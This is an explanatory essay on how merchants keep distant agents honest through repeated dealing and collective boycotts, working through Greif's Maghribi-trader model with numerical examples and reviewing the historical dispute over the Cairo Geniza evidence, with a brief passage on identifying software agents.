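# How groups punish dishonest agents they cannot watch closely, and what changes when agents can be copied or reset

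## Why one principal's threat is often not enough

A merchant ships cloth to an agent in a foreign port, who sells it, takes his pay and sends her the rest of the price. Suppose the buyer paid 150, but the agent reports 90 and pockets the other 60. The merchant is weeks of sailing away and prices in the port vary, so she cannot tell whether he lied or the market was bad. Suing him in a distant court may cost her more than she lost. She can still threaten to stop hiring him, and merchants can strengthen that threat by sharing news of misconduct and all refusing to deal with an agent who cheated any one of them. Economists and historians have studied such arrangements in long-distance trade, village lending and online markets. A newer question is whether they could restrain software agents, which the people who run them can copy, wipe or rename.

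Economists call the merchant a *principal*, a person or organisation that entrusts a task or property to someone else. The man in the port is her *agent*, who carries out the task and could profit by cheating. They call the problem *moral hazard*, in which one party chooses how to act while the other bears much of the harm and cannot observe the choice. An agent hired for a single shipment has no selfish reason to be honest, but *repeated dealing* gives him one because he could lose future work by cheating. How much that future work is worth to him now depends on his *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of money due at the next dealing. If dealings are a year apart, an agent with a δ of 0.9 values 10 due next year at 9 now, and 10 due the year after at 8.1. δ is also lower when the next dealing may never happen.

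### The condition for a single principal

Let the merchant pay the agent enough that he earns *r* more on each shipment than he could earn elsewhere. This is his pay premium. She hires him again as long as he is honest and never again once she catches him, while other merchants take no notice. That is *bilateral punishment*: only the principal whom the agent cheated stops hiring him. Assume for now that she always finds out before the next shipment. Cheating once brings the agent a gain *g* and costs him the premium on every later shipment, which is δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on, a series that sums to δr/(1 − δ). He does better by staying honest when

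g ≤ δr / (1 − δ).

Suppose the agent can gain 60 by stealing, earns a premium of 10 per shipment, and handles one shipment a year. At a δ of 0.9, stealing would lose him future premiums worth 90, so he stays honest. But a small drop in δ, to below 6/7 (about 0.86), is enough to make him cheat, and ordinary circumstances cause drops that large.

| Circumstances | δ from one shipment to the next | Value of the lost premiums | Premium that would keep him honest |
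|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment a year, no end in sight | 0.90 | 90 | 6.7 |
| One shipment every second year | 0.81 | 42.6 | 14.1 |
| One shipment every third year | 0.73 | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| One shipment a year, with a 30% chance each year that the merchant leaves the trade | 0.63 | 17.0 | 35.2 |

In the last three rows the merchant can still keep the agent honest by raising his pay, but if a shipment earns her only 20, she cannot afford a premium of 35 and keeps her cloth at home. Short relationships are a worse problem. If both sides expect exactly three more shipments after this one, the agent risks losing premiums worth 24.4 in total, and higher pay does not help, because on the final shipment he has no later premium to lose and cheats whatever she pays. A merchant who foresees this does not send the final shipment, so the one before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies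 all the way back to the first. An uncertain end weakens the threat less than a known one, because the agent always has some chance of another premium.

The condition also assumes that no one else will pay the agent the same premium after his dismissal. The premium is what he earns above his best pay elsewhere, including with the merchant's competitors. Suppose a competitor who hasn't heard about the cheating hires him at the same pay after he has missed one shipment. Then dismissal, the harshest punishment available to the first merchant, costs him only one year's premium, worth 9 today, while cheating gained him 60.

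The problem is most extreme in online markets such as eBay and Airbnb. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the two sides may be thousands of miles apart and often deal only once, and that courts step in only when the misconduct is egregious. A buyer who will never return has no future business to withhold, so bilateral punishment does not work. Any reason sellers have to be honest comes from the ratings that other buyers read.

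Informal lending offers a test of the same logic. Wolitzky reviews a 2009 study by Karlan and colleagues in two shantytown communities in Lima, with several hundred residents. In their model, a borrower can credibly promise to repay no more than the value of the relationships that a default would destroy. If lender and borrower have only their own friendship to lose, its value sets the limit, which is another form of the single-principal condition. Mutual friends who vouch for the borrower raise the limit, though each chain of friends adds only as much as its weakest friendship is worth. The researchers asked residents who they spent time with and who they had borrowed from, and found that direct and indirect ties mattered about equally for borrowing. Hours spent together are only a rough proxy for a friendship's value, so the finding doesn't prove the model, but it supports it and suggests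 that lenders in these places relied on more than their own threat to break off relations.

### What the principal can see

So far we have assumed that the merchant always catches an agent who cheats. Game theorists describe what players can find out about each other with a *monitoring structure*, in which every player receives a signal after each round and the probability of each signal depends on what the players did. There are three standard cases.

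- Under *perfect monitoring* everyone sees exactly what everyone did. Flatmates who sit in the same kitchen know who washed up.
- Under *imperfect public monitoring* everyone sees the same noisy signal. All the members of a football team know the score, but a defeat may come from slack training or from bad luck.
- Under *private monitoring* each player has a signal of their own. Each customer of a garage knows how their own car ran after the repair and nothing about the other cars.

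The merchant's information is both private and noisy. She has the agent's report and her own sense of the market, while another merchant has a different report.

Noise weakens her threat in a direct way. If she catches only half of all cheats and never blames an honest agent, the expected cost of cheating in the table's first row falls from 90 to 45, and the agent steals the 60. False alarms make matters worse. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a lecture given at MIT, presents a bound that applies to any equilibrium of any repeated game:

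gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

Detectability is the sum, over all possible signals, of the squared difference between a signal's probability when the player deviates and when he does not, divided by its probability when he does not. If a merchant flags half of all cheats and 5% of honest agents, detectability is about 4.3. If she flags half of all cheats and 25% of honest agents, it drops to 0.33, although she catches just as many cheats. The variance in the formula is that of a player's payoffs while everybody behaves as agreed. It matters because, when signals are noisy, pay can discourage cheating only if it varies with the signals, and then it will sometimes fall for an honest agent who was unlucky.

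Dealing more often, in smaller lots, strengthens a weak threat only to the extent that the gain in patience outweighs the loss of monitoring precision. More frequent dealing raises δ, but each report then covers a shorter stretch of trade and carries less information. According to general results that Wolitzky's lecture takes from his work with Takuo Sugaya, cooperation depends on the ratio of monitoring precision to 1 − δ. It is impossible when the ratio is small and, at least under public monitoring, possible when the ratio is large.

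Private monitoring adds a different kind of difficulty, which Wolitzky shows in a two-round game. In the first round, two partners each choose to work or shirk. Each gets 2 if both work, but a partner who shirks while the other works gets 3. In the second round, each gets 3 if both pick a good option, 1 if both pick a bad one, and nothing if their choices differ. When the partners can see each other's work, they can agree to pick the good option if both worked and the bad one otherwise. A partner who shirks then gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second, so both work.

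Now suppose each partner sees only a private signal of the other's work, and the errors in the two signals are independent. A partner who sees a bad signal, but believes the other worked as agreed, attributes it to error. He also learns nothing from it about what the other saw, so he still expects the other to pick the good option and picks it himself. Both partners can foresee that nobody will carry out the punishment, so both shirk, however rare the errors are. This result holds for every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would do strictly worse by deviating. Theorists have found ways around it, some of them delicate, in which players choose at random or are exactly indifferent between working and shirking.

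Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the complexity of such games to the players' lack of common information. Having the players publicly announce what they saw is therefore another appealing solution. If ten merchants each doubt an agent but don't know about each other's doubts, they are not yet organized to boycott the agent.

### One principal at a time, or many at once

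An agent may work for several principals one after another or at the same time, and later results depend on which. A ship's captain, for example, may serve one owner after another. His time with each owner is short but his career is long, so he can lose far more than his present job is worth if future owners refuse to hire him. Other owners also have time to hear that he cheated before he can cheat again.

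A commission agent in the port may instead sell for ten merchants in the same season. Suppose each ships every second year and pays a premium of 10, as in the table. If the agent cheats one merchant and only that one drops him, he gains 60 and loses 42.6. If all ten drop him, he loses 426, far more than he gained. But if he cheats all ten in the same season, before any of them can warn the others, he gains 600. Both the gain and the loss are then ten times as large as with one merchant, so cheating is profitable again.

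### Two meanings of a group sanction

"Group punishment" can mean punishment by a group or punishment of a group. In a *collective boycott*, every principal in the group refuses to hire an agent who cheated any one of them. The economic historian Avner Greif called this "multilateral punishment" and made it known through his work on the medieval Maghribi traders, although Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the traders' coalition existed. Under *collective responsibility*, members of the agent's own group, such as his family or fellow townsmen, are held liable for what he did. A boycott requires principals to know which individual cheated. If they know only where he came from, collective responsibility can still work, but it makes people who did nothing liable.

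Game theorists use a similar phrase, "collective punishment", for yet another idea. In models where strangers meet at random and cannot identify each other, it means that anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody, until cooperation collapses throughout the population. The fear of setting this off can keep people honest, but it fades in a large population because the effects of one person's cheating take too long to reach them. Wolitzky also argues that once players are even slightly unsure what sort of people they face, a community needs sanctions against named individuals, which require a good deal of information and communication.

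A community can be less robust than a pair. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares a fixed partnership with a large population that uses a forgiving version of this spreading punishment. As noise and the gain from cheating rise, welfare falls faster in the population than in the partnership.

### Where a software agent fits

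A software agent's *controller* is the person or organisation that runs it and keeps what it earns. Other firms may have built or supplied the agent, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes the actors who design, deploy and use such systems. A *model* is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how the system responds, and an *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own task and memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that what looks like a single agent is often several instances of several models. They call tying an AI's act to a human "thin" identification, and telling one AI agent from another "thick" identification. The merchant who dismisses her agent in the port knows whom she is dismissing, but a principal who refuses to deal with a software agent again has to decide whether to refuse the instance, the model or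 the controller.

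## How a shared boycott makes honesty cheaper

The simplest case of a boycott is one against a single person who keeps the same name for life. Avner Greif published the standard model of this case in 1993, with the Maghribi traders in mind, and *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) restates it in a slightly simpler form. The *honesty wage* is the lowest pay at which an agent does better by staying honest than by cheating once. The model's main result is that this wage is lower when merchants boycott cheats together than when each merchant punishes alone. The difference can determine whether merchants hire agents at all.

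### The market for agents

The model has M merchants and A agents, with A greater than M, so some agents are always out of work. We can think of each period as a trading season. In each season, a merchant employs at most one agent and an agent works for at most one merchant, so the model leaves out commission agents who serve many merchants at once.

A merchant who trades without an agent earns κ. With an honest agent the season brings in γ, out of which she pays him a wage W. An agent who cheats takes α in place of his wage and leaves her with nothing. An agent without a merchant earns w elsewhere, and everyone has the same discount factor δ. Greif assumes that

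- γ > κ + w, so that hiring an honest agent creates value;
- γ > α > w, so that cheating tempts the agent but destroys some of the value;
- κ > γ − α, so that a merchant would rather trade alone than pay an agent as much as he could steal.

After each season the merchant decides whether to keep her agent. With probability τ she has to part with him whatever he did, for instance because she gives up the route. Much of the argument depends on this *forced separation*, because it sends honest agents back to look for work, when their record matters.

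An honest agent who is looking for work finds it in a given season with probability h. When nobody cheats, τM merchants are looking for an agent at the start of a season, and A − (1 − τ)M agents are free, so

h = τM / (A − (1 − τ)M).

A cheat looking for work finds it with probability h_c. Under bilateral punishment, h_c equals h if we neglect the small chance that he meets the merchant he cheated. Under a collective boycott, h_c is zero.

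### From three equations to a wage

Let V be the value today of everything an honest agent with a job can expect to earn, now and later. Let U be the same for an honest agent who is looking for work, and U_c for a cheat who is looking for work. Then

V = W + δ[(1 − τ)V + τU]

U = hV + (1 − h)(w + δU)

V ≥ α + δU_c.

The first equation adds this season's wage to the discounted value of next season, when the agent either still has his job or has lost it through forced separation. In the second, the agent either finds a merchant at once or earns w and tries again a season later. The third is the condition for honesty, which requires that keeping the job be worth at least as much as taking α now and starting next season as a dismissed cheat.

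The honesty wage is the W at which the third line holds with equality. Under bilateral punishment U_c is the same as U, and solving the equations gives

W = α − δ(1 − τ)(1 − h)(α − w).

If cheating had no consequences, the merchant would have to pay the agent the full α. The more dismissal would hurt him, the less she has to pay. Dismissal hurts him only if he would otherwise have kept the job (probability 1 − τ) and doesn't find another one straight away (probability 1 − h).

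Under a boycott a cheat earns w for ever, so U_c is w/(1 − δ), and the honesty wage becomes

W = α − δ(α − w)[(1 − τ) + τh / (1 − δ(1 − h))].

The first term no longer contains the factor 1 − h, because a cheat can no longer get another job. The new second term stands for the jobs that an honest agent would have found after a forced separation and that a cheat will never get.

Greif proved that this wage is always above w and that, with everything else held fixed, a higher δ or h lowers it and a higher τ, w or α raises it. He also proved that a merchant who considers hiring a known cheat during a boycott has to pay him a higher honesty wage, W_c > W, so she prefers an agent with a clean record. Finally, he proved that because merchants hire only if W ≤ γ − κ, a boycott can support trade where bilateral punishment cannot, and lowers wages where both can support it.

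### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 merchants and 150 agents, with δ = 0.9, τ = 0.5, w = 1 and α = 5. This illustration is worked out from the three equations, and its figures are not Greif's and do not describe any historical market. At the start of each season, 50 merchants are looking for an agent and 100 agents are free, so h is 0.5.

Under a boycott, a known cheat earns 1 every season, which is worth 10 in total. Cheating is therefore worth 5 now plus 0.9 × 10 later, or 14, and an honest agent's job must be worth 14 as well. From the second equation, an honest agent who is looking for work has prospects worth 13.64. The first equation then gives the wage:

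W = 14 − 0.45 × 14 − 0.45 × 13.64 = 1.56.

Under bilateral punishment, an agent who cheats goes back into the same pool as everyone else. Prospects in the pool are then worth 30, so cheating is worth 5 + 27 = 32, and the merchant has to pay 4.10 to make honesty worth as much.

Suppose a merchant takes in 8 with an honest agent and 5 without one. Her surplus from hiring is 3, so she can afford to pay an agent 1.56 but not 4.10. If merchants punish only for themselves, then, nobody hires an agent.

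Here the agents gain from the boycott too. With it, even unemployed agents have prospects worth 13.64, compared with 10 without it, when every agent would earn 1 a season. But if the surplus were 4.5, merchants would hire with or without the boycott, and it would only move 2.54 per season from each working agent to his merchant. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, likewise notes that a lower premium affects both efficiency and the division of the gains.

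The same equations show which markets need a boycott most. Each row below changes one figure and recalculates h.

| Change to the example | h | Honesty wage, bilateral punishment | Honesty wage, collective boycott | Wage a known cheat would need during the boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.10 | 1.56 | 3.20 |
| 110 agents instead of 150 | 0.83 | 4.70 | 1.44 | 3.20 |
| 300 agents | 0.20 | 3.56 | 1.91 | 3.20 |
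| Forced separation in 10% of seasons | 0.17 | 2.30 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Forced separation in 90% of seasons | 0.64 | 4.87 | 1.57 | 4.64 |
| δ of 0.8 | 0.50 | 4.20 | 2.07 | 3.40 |

A shortage of agents weakens a single merchant's threat to dismiss a cheat but strengthens the threat of a boycott. With only 110 agents, a dismissed cheat soon finds another merchant to hire him. Under a boycott nobody hires him, so he loses the nearly constant work that honest agents get.

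The boycott helps most when relationships are short. When nine in ten relationships end each season, bilateral punishment requires a wage close to the full 5. The wage under a boycott hardly changes with turnover, because an agent who often loses his merchant also often finds a new one if he has a good reputation. When only one in ten relationships ends each season, the bilateral wage is 2.30, which merchants can afford without each other's help. If jobs lasted forever, a dismissed agent would find no vacancies, and the wage would be 1.40 with or without a boycott.

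### Why merchants who lost nothing join in

A merchant the agent never cheated has no grievance against him and may need someone with his experience. Why should she refuse to hire him?

In Greif's model, an employer refuses to hire a known cheat because he is too expensive. An honest agent who loses his job through forced separation still has prospects worth 13.64, while a known cheat has prospects worth 10. The difference of 3.64 is the value of a clean record to an agent looking for work, and fear of losing it helps keep an honest agent honest. The cheat has already lost it, so a new employer can only threaten to take away the job itself. He therefore needs a wage of 3.20 to stay honest, more than twice the usual wage. He may offer to work for 1.56, but she should refuse, because at that wage he does better by stealing from her. Her surplus from hiring is only 3, so she would rather trade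 alone than pay him 3.20.

The argument requires each merchant to expect the others to refuse to hire the cheat. Merchants need not be loyal to each other, angry, or convinced that he has a worse character than other agents. If they would all hire him, his prospects would be as good as anyone's, he would need no more pay than an honest agent, and no merchant would have a reason to turn him away. Greif therefore shows that a boycott can sustain itself once merchants expect it, not that they will start one. Harbord points out that a market in which nobody ever hires an agent is also an equilibrium.

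Merchants also have less incentive to join the boycott as relationships get longer. With forced separation in 10% of seasons, a known cheat costs only 0.24 more than an honest agent, as the table shows. If relationships never ended, he would cost the same, and merchants would be indifferent between the two, a case Greif calls a knife-edge. Where turnover is low, something else has to stop merchants from hiring known cheats.

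Merchants may avoid a cheat because they believe he is a bad type. Agents differ in ways that merchants cannot see, and cheating may reveal that an agent is unusually impatient or in debt. In the example, an agent with a δ of 0.5 would need to be paid 3.33 to stay honest, even with a clean record. If merchants pay him the usual 1.56, he steals at the first opportunity, and anyone who hears of it has reason to expect him to steal again. A merchant who thinks this way avoids him whatever other merchants do, and this motive doesn't depend on turnover either.

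But the belief needs some basis. In Greif's model, all agents are alike and none of them cheats as long as the merchants pay the honesty wage, so if one does cheat, the other merchants learn nothing definite about him. Harbord notes that theorists disagree about what people should infer from an event that was never supposed to happen. Real agents do differ, so this motive is more plausible outside the model than in it. But merchants who act on it may permanently shut out a man who stole once under unusual pressure.

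The other possible reason merchants join a boycott is that those who don't are punished themselves. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that sanctions from third parties can keep people cooperating even when they keep changing partners. In one version, each person carries a label that changes by a fixed rule based on their actions, and such labels let a community sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. Among merchants, the rule could be that anyone who hires a known cheat loses her good standing, and agents may then cheat her without penalty. A merchant would then refuse to hire the cheat even if he charged little and would serve her honestly.

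Such a rule needs much better information than Greif's boycott. If an agent is on record as having kept a merchant's goods, the next merchant also has to know whether the agent was robbing an honest merchant or punishing one who had hired a cheat. Wolitzky similarly distinguishes between knowing only a partner's past actions and knowing their context or the partner's social standing. How much cooperation a large population can support often depends on which kind of information its members have.

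There is also some doubt whether people punish those who fail to punish. Greif and Harbord both leave out such punishments because they consider them historically implausible, and Harbord cites a claim by the economist Herbert Gintis that small-scale societies offer no examples. There is better evidence for a simpler rule, that an agent who cheats a cheat does not face a boycott. According to Greif, this was the custom among the Maghribis, and Harbord mentions similar practices among the Orma herders of East Africa and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa. The rule leaves a cheat open to being cheated, but it doesn't punish a merchant who hires him.

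A shared boycott can still be a powerful threat if agents are also merchants. Harbord models pairs of traders who each sell the other's goods. A trader who cheats his partner can no longer find anyone to sell for him, because whoever did so could cheat him without being punished. With the figures used above, a trader earns 8 a season with an agent and 5 without. Cheating would gain him 5, but he would lose 3 a season from the next season on, a loss worth 27 today. His partner therefore doesn't need to pay him to keep him honest. Harbord simplifies by leaving out forced separation, but the result fits a practice he wants to explain, in which Maghribi traders handled each other's goods without charge.

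### Whether the victim dismisses the cheat

So far we have assumed that a cheated merchant dismisses her agent and tells the others. Harbord argues that in Greif's model she may have no reason to do either. Suppose only she knows what happened. All agents are alike, and she expects any agent who receives the honesty wage to be honest from now on, including the one who just cheated her, as long as nobody else finds out and his prospects stay intact. If finding a replacement costs her anything, she keeps him and says nothing. Agents can foresee this, so they all cheat, and merchants who foresee that hire nobody.

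Greif avoids the problem by assuming that every agent's conduct is public, so the victim cannot protect her agent's reputation by keeping quiet. Other merchants will refuse him anyway, so she would have to pay him 3.20 if she kept him, and she prefers a new agent at 1.56 unless the search is very costly. Harbord doubts that Maghribi traders could observe each other's agents this well. Agents usually earned a wage plus a share of the profits, on terms that outsiders would not have known, so outsiders could hardly tell whether an agent had kept too much unless his merchant accused him.

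Harbord's own solution is compensation, which was also a Maghribi practice. The merchants boycott a cheat only until he has paid his victim. Harbord derives the most the agent would be willing to pay. In the example, this is 3.44 if he pays at once and keeps his job, or 3.64 if he pays a season later, after the merchant has dismissed him. The second figure equals the value of a clean record to an agent looking for work. A cheat who pays at once keeps 5 − 3.44 = 1.56, the wage he would have earned by being honest. He therefore gains nothing by cheating, and the honesty wage does not change.

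The victim now has a reason to dismiss an agent who doesn't pay. She can expect 3.64 next season, worth 3.27 today, so dismissal is worthwhile unless finding a replacement costs more than that. She doesn't recover her whole loss, because an agent who pays at once gives her 3.44, compared with the 6.44 she would have had after an honest season.

But compensation also gives merchants a reason to accuse honest agents. A merchant who makes a false accusation now collects 3.44, whereas in Greif's original version she gains nothing. Harbord assumes that a merchant who lies is found out with some probability, and that her next agent can then cheat her for one season without being punished. With the example's figures, lying is unprofitable if the chance of exposure is at least 37%. Witnesses could make exposure more likely, and Greif reports that Maghribi agents did important business in front of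 other members of the group and named them in their letters. The arrangement therefore needs a way to settle disputes that is right reasonably often, though it no longer needs everyone to see everything.

### When the other assumptions fail

A boycott can work even if some merchants never hear that an agent is a cheat. If a quarter of them never hear, and he robs each of those who hires him, the honesty wage in the example rises from 1.56 to 2.20. If half never hear, it rises to 2.83, which is still below the 3 that merchants can afford. Trade stops only when about 57% never hear, though with a smaller surplus it would stop at a lower percentage. These calculations also assume that a merchant always recognises when she has been cheated, and that a cheat cannot come back under a new name. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the threat of exclusion as powerful in small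 groups, where members can accurately observe what a person does, and contrast them with large groups, where people know less about each other's past.

**Honest replacements are plentiful.** In the example, 100 of the 150 agents work in any season, so if merchants have branded more than 50 as cheats, some merchants can no longer find an honest agent. Those merchants would trade alone if the surplus were 3, but if it were 4 they would be willing to pay a cheat the 3.20 he needs. Hiring him would give other cheats hope of finding work. Agents would then have less to fear from dismissal, so every agent's wage would have to rise. Harbord points out that Greif's strategies are therefore not strictly an equilibrium in every situation that could arise, and fixes this by having merchants stop hiring altogether once honest agents run short. The shortage never arises if nobody cheats and nobody is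 wrongly accused, but if merchants sometimes blame innocent agents, it eventually will unless new agents enter the trade.

Agents from outside the group cost more, however. Harbord considers an outsider whom merchants would not normally hire again after his first job. He has no future in the group to protect, so merchants must pay him the same 3.20 as a known cheat to keep him honest. Merchants therefore prefer insiders, and the group stays closed without a formal rule against strangers. That keeps the honesty wage low for members, but it also shuts out newcomers who may be honest and makes members harder to replace.

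The boycott keeps a cheat from earning more than w, assuming that people outside the group won't hire him for more. If outsiders who don't care about his record pay him 2 instead of 1, the honesty wage rises to 2.42. Above about 2.67, the merchants can no longer afford it, even if all of them join the boycott. This assumption also matters for the historical case, because Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis did business with people outside their group too.

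Research on a different kind of cooperation suggests that sanctions often apply only within a group. Wolitzky reviews a 2005 study of rural western Kenya by Miguel and Gugerty, who found that primary schools in ethnically mixed areas had less money and that wells there were in worse repair. School committee minutes in these areas also recorded fewer sanctions against parents who had not paid. The researchers concluded that people can put pressure on members of their own ethnic group but not on others, though they assumed this in their formal model rather than deriving it. In a laboratory experiment in Kampala by Habyarimana and colleagues, participants were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were, which fits fear of punishment better than fondness for one's own group.

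**A shared boycott is weaker when merchants disagree about what counts as cheating.** An agent who sold too early at a poor price may look careless to one merchant and dishonest to another. Late payment could have divided traders in this way, but apparently did not. Greif's 1989 article reports that it is the only misconduct that recurs in the Maghribi letters, and that eleventh-century traders did not regard it as misconduct, probably because cash was short. If half the merchants had treated late payment as theft and the other half had accepted it, an agent who held on to a merchant's money could still have worked for the second half. To keep him honest, merchants would have had to pay him as much as if only half of them had heard what he did.

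## The historical evidence and the dispute over it

Greif built his model to explain how the Maghribi traders did business, and since 2008 scholars have argued over whether these merchants ever boycotted anyone. They were Jews from the Muslim West (North Africa west of Egypt, plus Muslim Sicily and Spain). In the eleventh century they traded from Spain to Constantinople, often through other merchants who sold their goods in distant ports.

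Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat, now Old Cairo. A geniza is a room where a congregation puts discarded writings that may contain the name of God. In Fustat people also left business letters, accounts and court records there. Most of the letters are in Arabic written in Hebrew characters. The historian Moshe Gil has published 818 documents about known traders. Nobody deposited the papers systematically, so no trader's correspondence is complete.

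Greif's original studies drew on about 250 documents, and he found 330 names in 175 of them. Family members made up less than 12% of the agency relations, so trust between relatives cannot explain most of the trade. Fewer than 5% of the documents mention misconduct. We would expect a low figure if fear of a boycott kept agents honest, because merchants rarely have to carry out a threat that works, but also if agents were honest for some other reason or merchants settled most quarrels face to face. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) quotes his critics' complaint that this reasoning lets him count missing evidence as a sign of success. He answers that fitting the facts does not by itself prove a model, and that the question has to be settled from the documents.

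Some agents worked for pay, but about three-quarters of agency relations were what historians call "formal friendships", according to a count that Greif takes from the historian Jessica Goldberg. In a formal friendship, or *suhba*, two merchants handled each other's business without charge. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, finds this hard to reconcile with a model in which merchants keep agents honest by paying them extra. Greif suggested to her that a merchant could provide this premium by serving his partner especially well. She objects that the partner would then owe him more in return, which cancels the premium. Harbord's version of the boycott avoids the problem because his traders stay honest so that others will keep selling their goods.

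### The five letters

Greif's direct evidence for a boycott consists of five cases, and both sides have gone through them almost word by word.

In March 1055 Abun ben Zedaka wrote from Jerusalem to Hayyim ben Ammar, a trader with family in Palermo who was then in Alexandria. Abun complained that people were saying he had taken a Maghribi gentleman's money, even when the conversation was about something else. Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and Nahray ben Nissim, the most important Maghribi trader in Fustat, had stopped answering them. Greif interpreted this as a boycott. In his account, traders heard that Abun had embezzled from one of them, merchants as far away as Sicily ended their agency relations with him, and they resumed business only after he had paid compensation.

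Edwards and Ogilvie printed a long translation of the letter in 2008 and found much less in it than Greif had. Abun doesn't identify the gentleman as a merchant, and the quarrel may have concerned an inheritance. He also mentions something a person heard in "the court of the Head", which Edwards and Ogilvie took to be a court of law. Only Nahray seems to have broken off contact, and Hayyim, the man with the Sicilian connection, was still corresponding with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie found no mention of compensation in this letter or in the two others that Greif cited. By 1059 Abun was doing business with Nahray again.

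Greif refutes some of these points in his reply. The word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. Gil thought the money came from the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Goldberg concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or finding associates.

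The evidence is weakest for Sicily. Greif argues that Hayyim must have been in touch with his brothers and brothers-in-law there. That makes it likely that the news reached Palermo, but it doesn't show that anyone in Palermo stopped dealing with Abun. His exclusion was also incomplete. Bernstein notes that Abun looked after an ailing relative of Nahray's in Jerusalem and was still writing to Hayyim in 1059. Harbord's version of the boycott depends on the claim that a cheat could end his exclusion by compensating his victim, and the case doesn't support that claim.

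Samhun ben Da'ud, in Qayrawan in Tunisia, had asked Joseph ibn Awkal in Fustat to pay two of Samhun's creditors there. Joseph withheld the money, apparently because he thought Samhun had sent him too small a share of their profits. The unpaid creditors wrote letters condemning Samhun, who complained that the letters had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation.

In one translation the letters arrive "here to everyone", which would limit the audience to Qayrawan, but according to Greif the translator added "here". Even if the letters reached only Qayrawan, the accusation travelled some 1,300 miles between the traders' two main centres, and Samhun expected it to hurt him. But he names nobody who stopped dealing with him because of it. The only sanction in the letter came from Joseph, who was a party to the dispute, so the letter is good evidence that news spread but poor evidence of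 a boycott.

Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, a trader in al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, of keeping money he owed the merchant. Yahya wrote that people became hostile and that his late father's debtors conspired not to pay. People outside the quarrel did act in this case, but Edwards and Ogilvie point out that they did so only when a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and that the affair stopped after a judge dealt with the document. They conclude that traders relied mainly on the law.

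Greif draws the opposite conclusion from the same file. Yahya's accuser had already gone to court several times without getting his money, and now threatened to make the matter known to Jewish communities in the east and west, particularly in Jerusalem. Yahya wrote that he would obey a judgment but that his only wish was to clear his name. The legal paper in this case seems to have worked largely by making the accusation public, so it is hard to credit either the law or reputation alone. Yahya's debtors also gained by joining in the punishment, because they withheld money they owed him, whereas a merchant who refuses to hire a capable agent gives something up.

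Maymun ben Khalfa wrote from Palermo to Nahray, who blamed an agent for a loss. He said that the agent was not at fault and that the matter "worries all of us". Greif explains this worry with his model, in which a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest, whoever employs him. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the agent was the merchants' official representative in Palermo, who stored goods and transferred payments for absent traders, in which case they would all have worried anyway. Greif says that the original text calls him only "our respectable elder". Bernstein adds that Maymun was the brother-in-law of Palermo's representative, whose job gave him reason to protect local traders' reputations. Any of these motives would explain Maymun's concern, and we can't tell from his letter which is right.

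**Khalluf ben Musa.** Khalluf, also in Palermo, sold Yeshua ben Ismail's pepper at a low price because he feared suspicion. He later sold his own for more and shared the gain with Yeshua. In the letter reporting this, he asked to settle their accounts. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his standing with other merchants, since he wanted less to do with Yeshua in future. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted an easy exit from a difficult partnership, which ended only after he sued. They also quote him saying that he would never have become Yeshua's partner if he had listened to what people said. Greif answers that the lawsuit came twelve years later and concerned accounting.

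In Bernstein's reading, Khalluf had a more specific reason to be careful. Yeshua was a smaller merchant than Khalluf but had close ties to Nahray and other leading families, so he could have spread a complaint through all the main trading centres. This supports the view that traders feared gossip, but Khalluf's remark is direct evidence that a merchant could hear bad reports of a man and still go into business with him.

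### Whether courts did the work instead

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that merchants needed a boycott less than Greif supposed because they could go to court. The Maghribis had Jewish courts and could also use Muslim ones. Gil held that business associations were generally based on a deed drawn up by a court. S. D. Goitein, the other leading scholar of the Geniza, described both informal friendships that lasted for decades and short partnerships for particular ventures. One merchant in Qayrawan had a court certify all his partner's letters, in three copies, to prove that the partner owed him money.

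That partner was dead, however. Greif (2008), who answered the critics with quantitative evidence, emphasizes such examples in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Jewish law required a court to divide a dead man's estate, so anyone with a claim on it had to go to court, whether or not he thought courts disciplined agents well.

| What the documents contain | Count |
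|---|---|
| Agency relations with no legal contract | About 75% |
| Text discussing any legal action | Under 1% in Greif's summary; just over 1% in the study by Goldberg that he cites |
| Court documents about agency disputes | 3, or at most 6, out of 745 documents |
| Court documents about dead traders' estates | 13 out of 29 court documents |
| Agency disputes in court among Maghribis, in all the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite | At most 4, none of them in a Muslim court |

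The counts refute the claim that courts were the main means of controlling agents, but they are weaker evidence that courts were unimportant. The 745 documents include letters of every kind. If about 5% mention a dispute, as Greif says, that is roughly 37 documents, and three to six court documents are not negligible compared with 37. Greif himself warns against judging a court by its caseload, since a court that frightens people into honesty will have few cases, and he faces the same difficulty with the boycott.

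Greif therefore puts more weight on what the courts could do. A Jewish court had trouble tracing an agent who moved away and could not independently check what he reported from a foreign market. It awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. In a case from 1085, a merchant in Alexandria whose former partner had been avoiding him for about ten years sued only after hearing that the man was in Fustat. Such a court could do little to deter a distant agent from misreporting a price. But Greif also says that courts made misconduct public, helped to define it and recorded settlements, so in his account they contributed to the reputation system.

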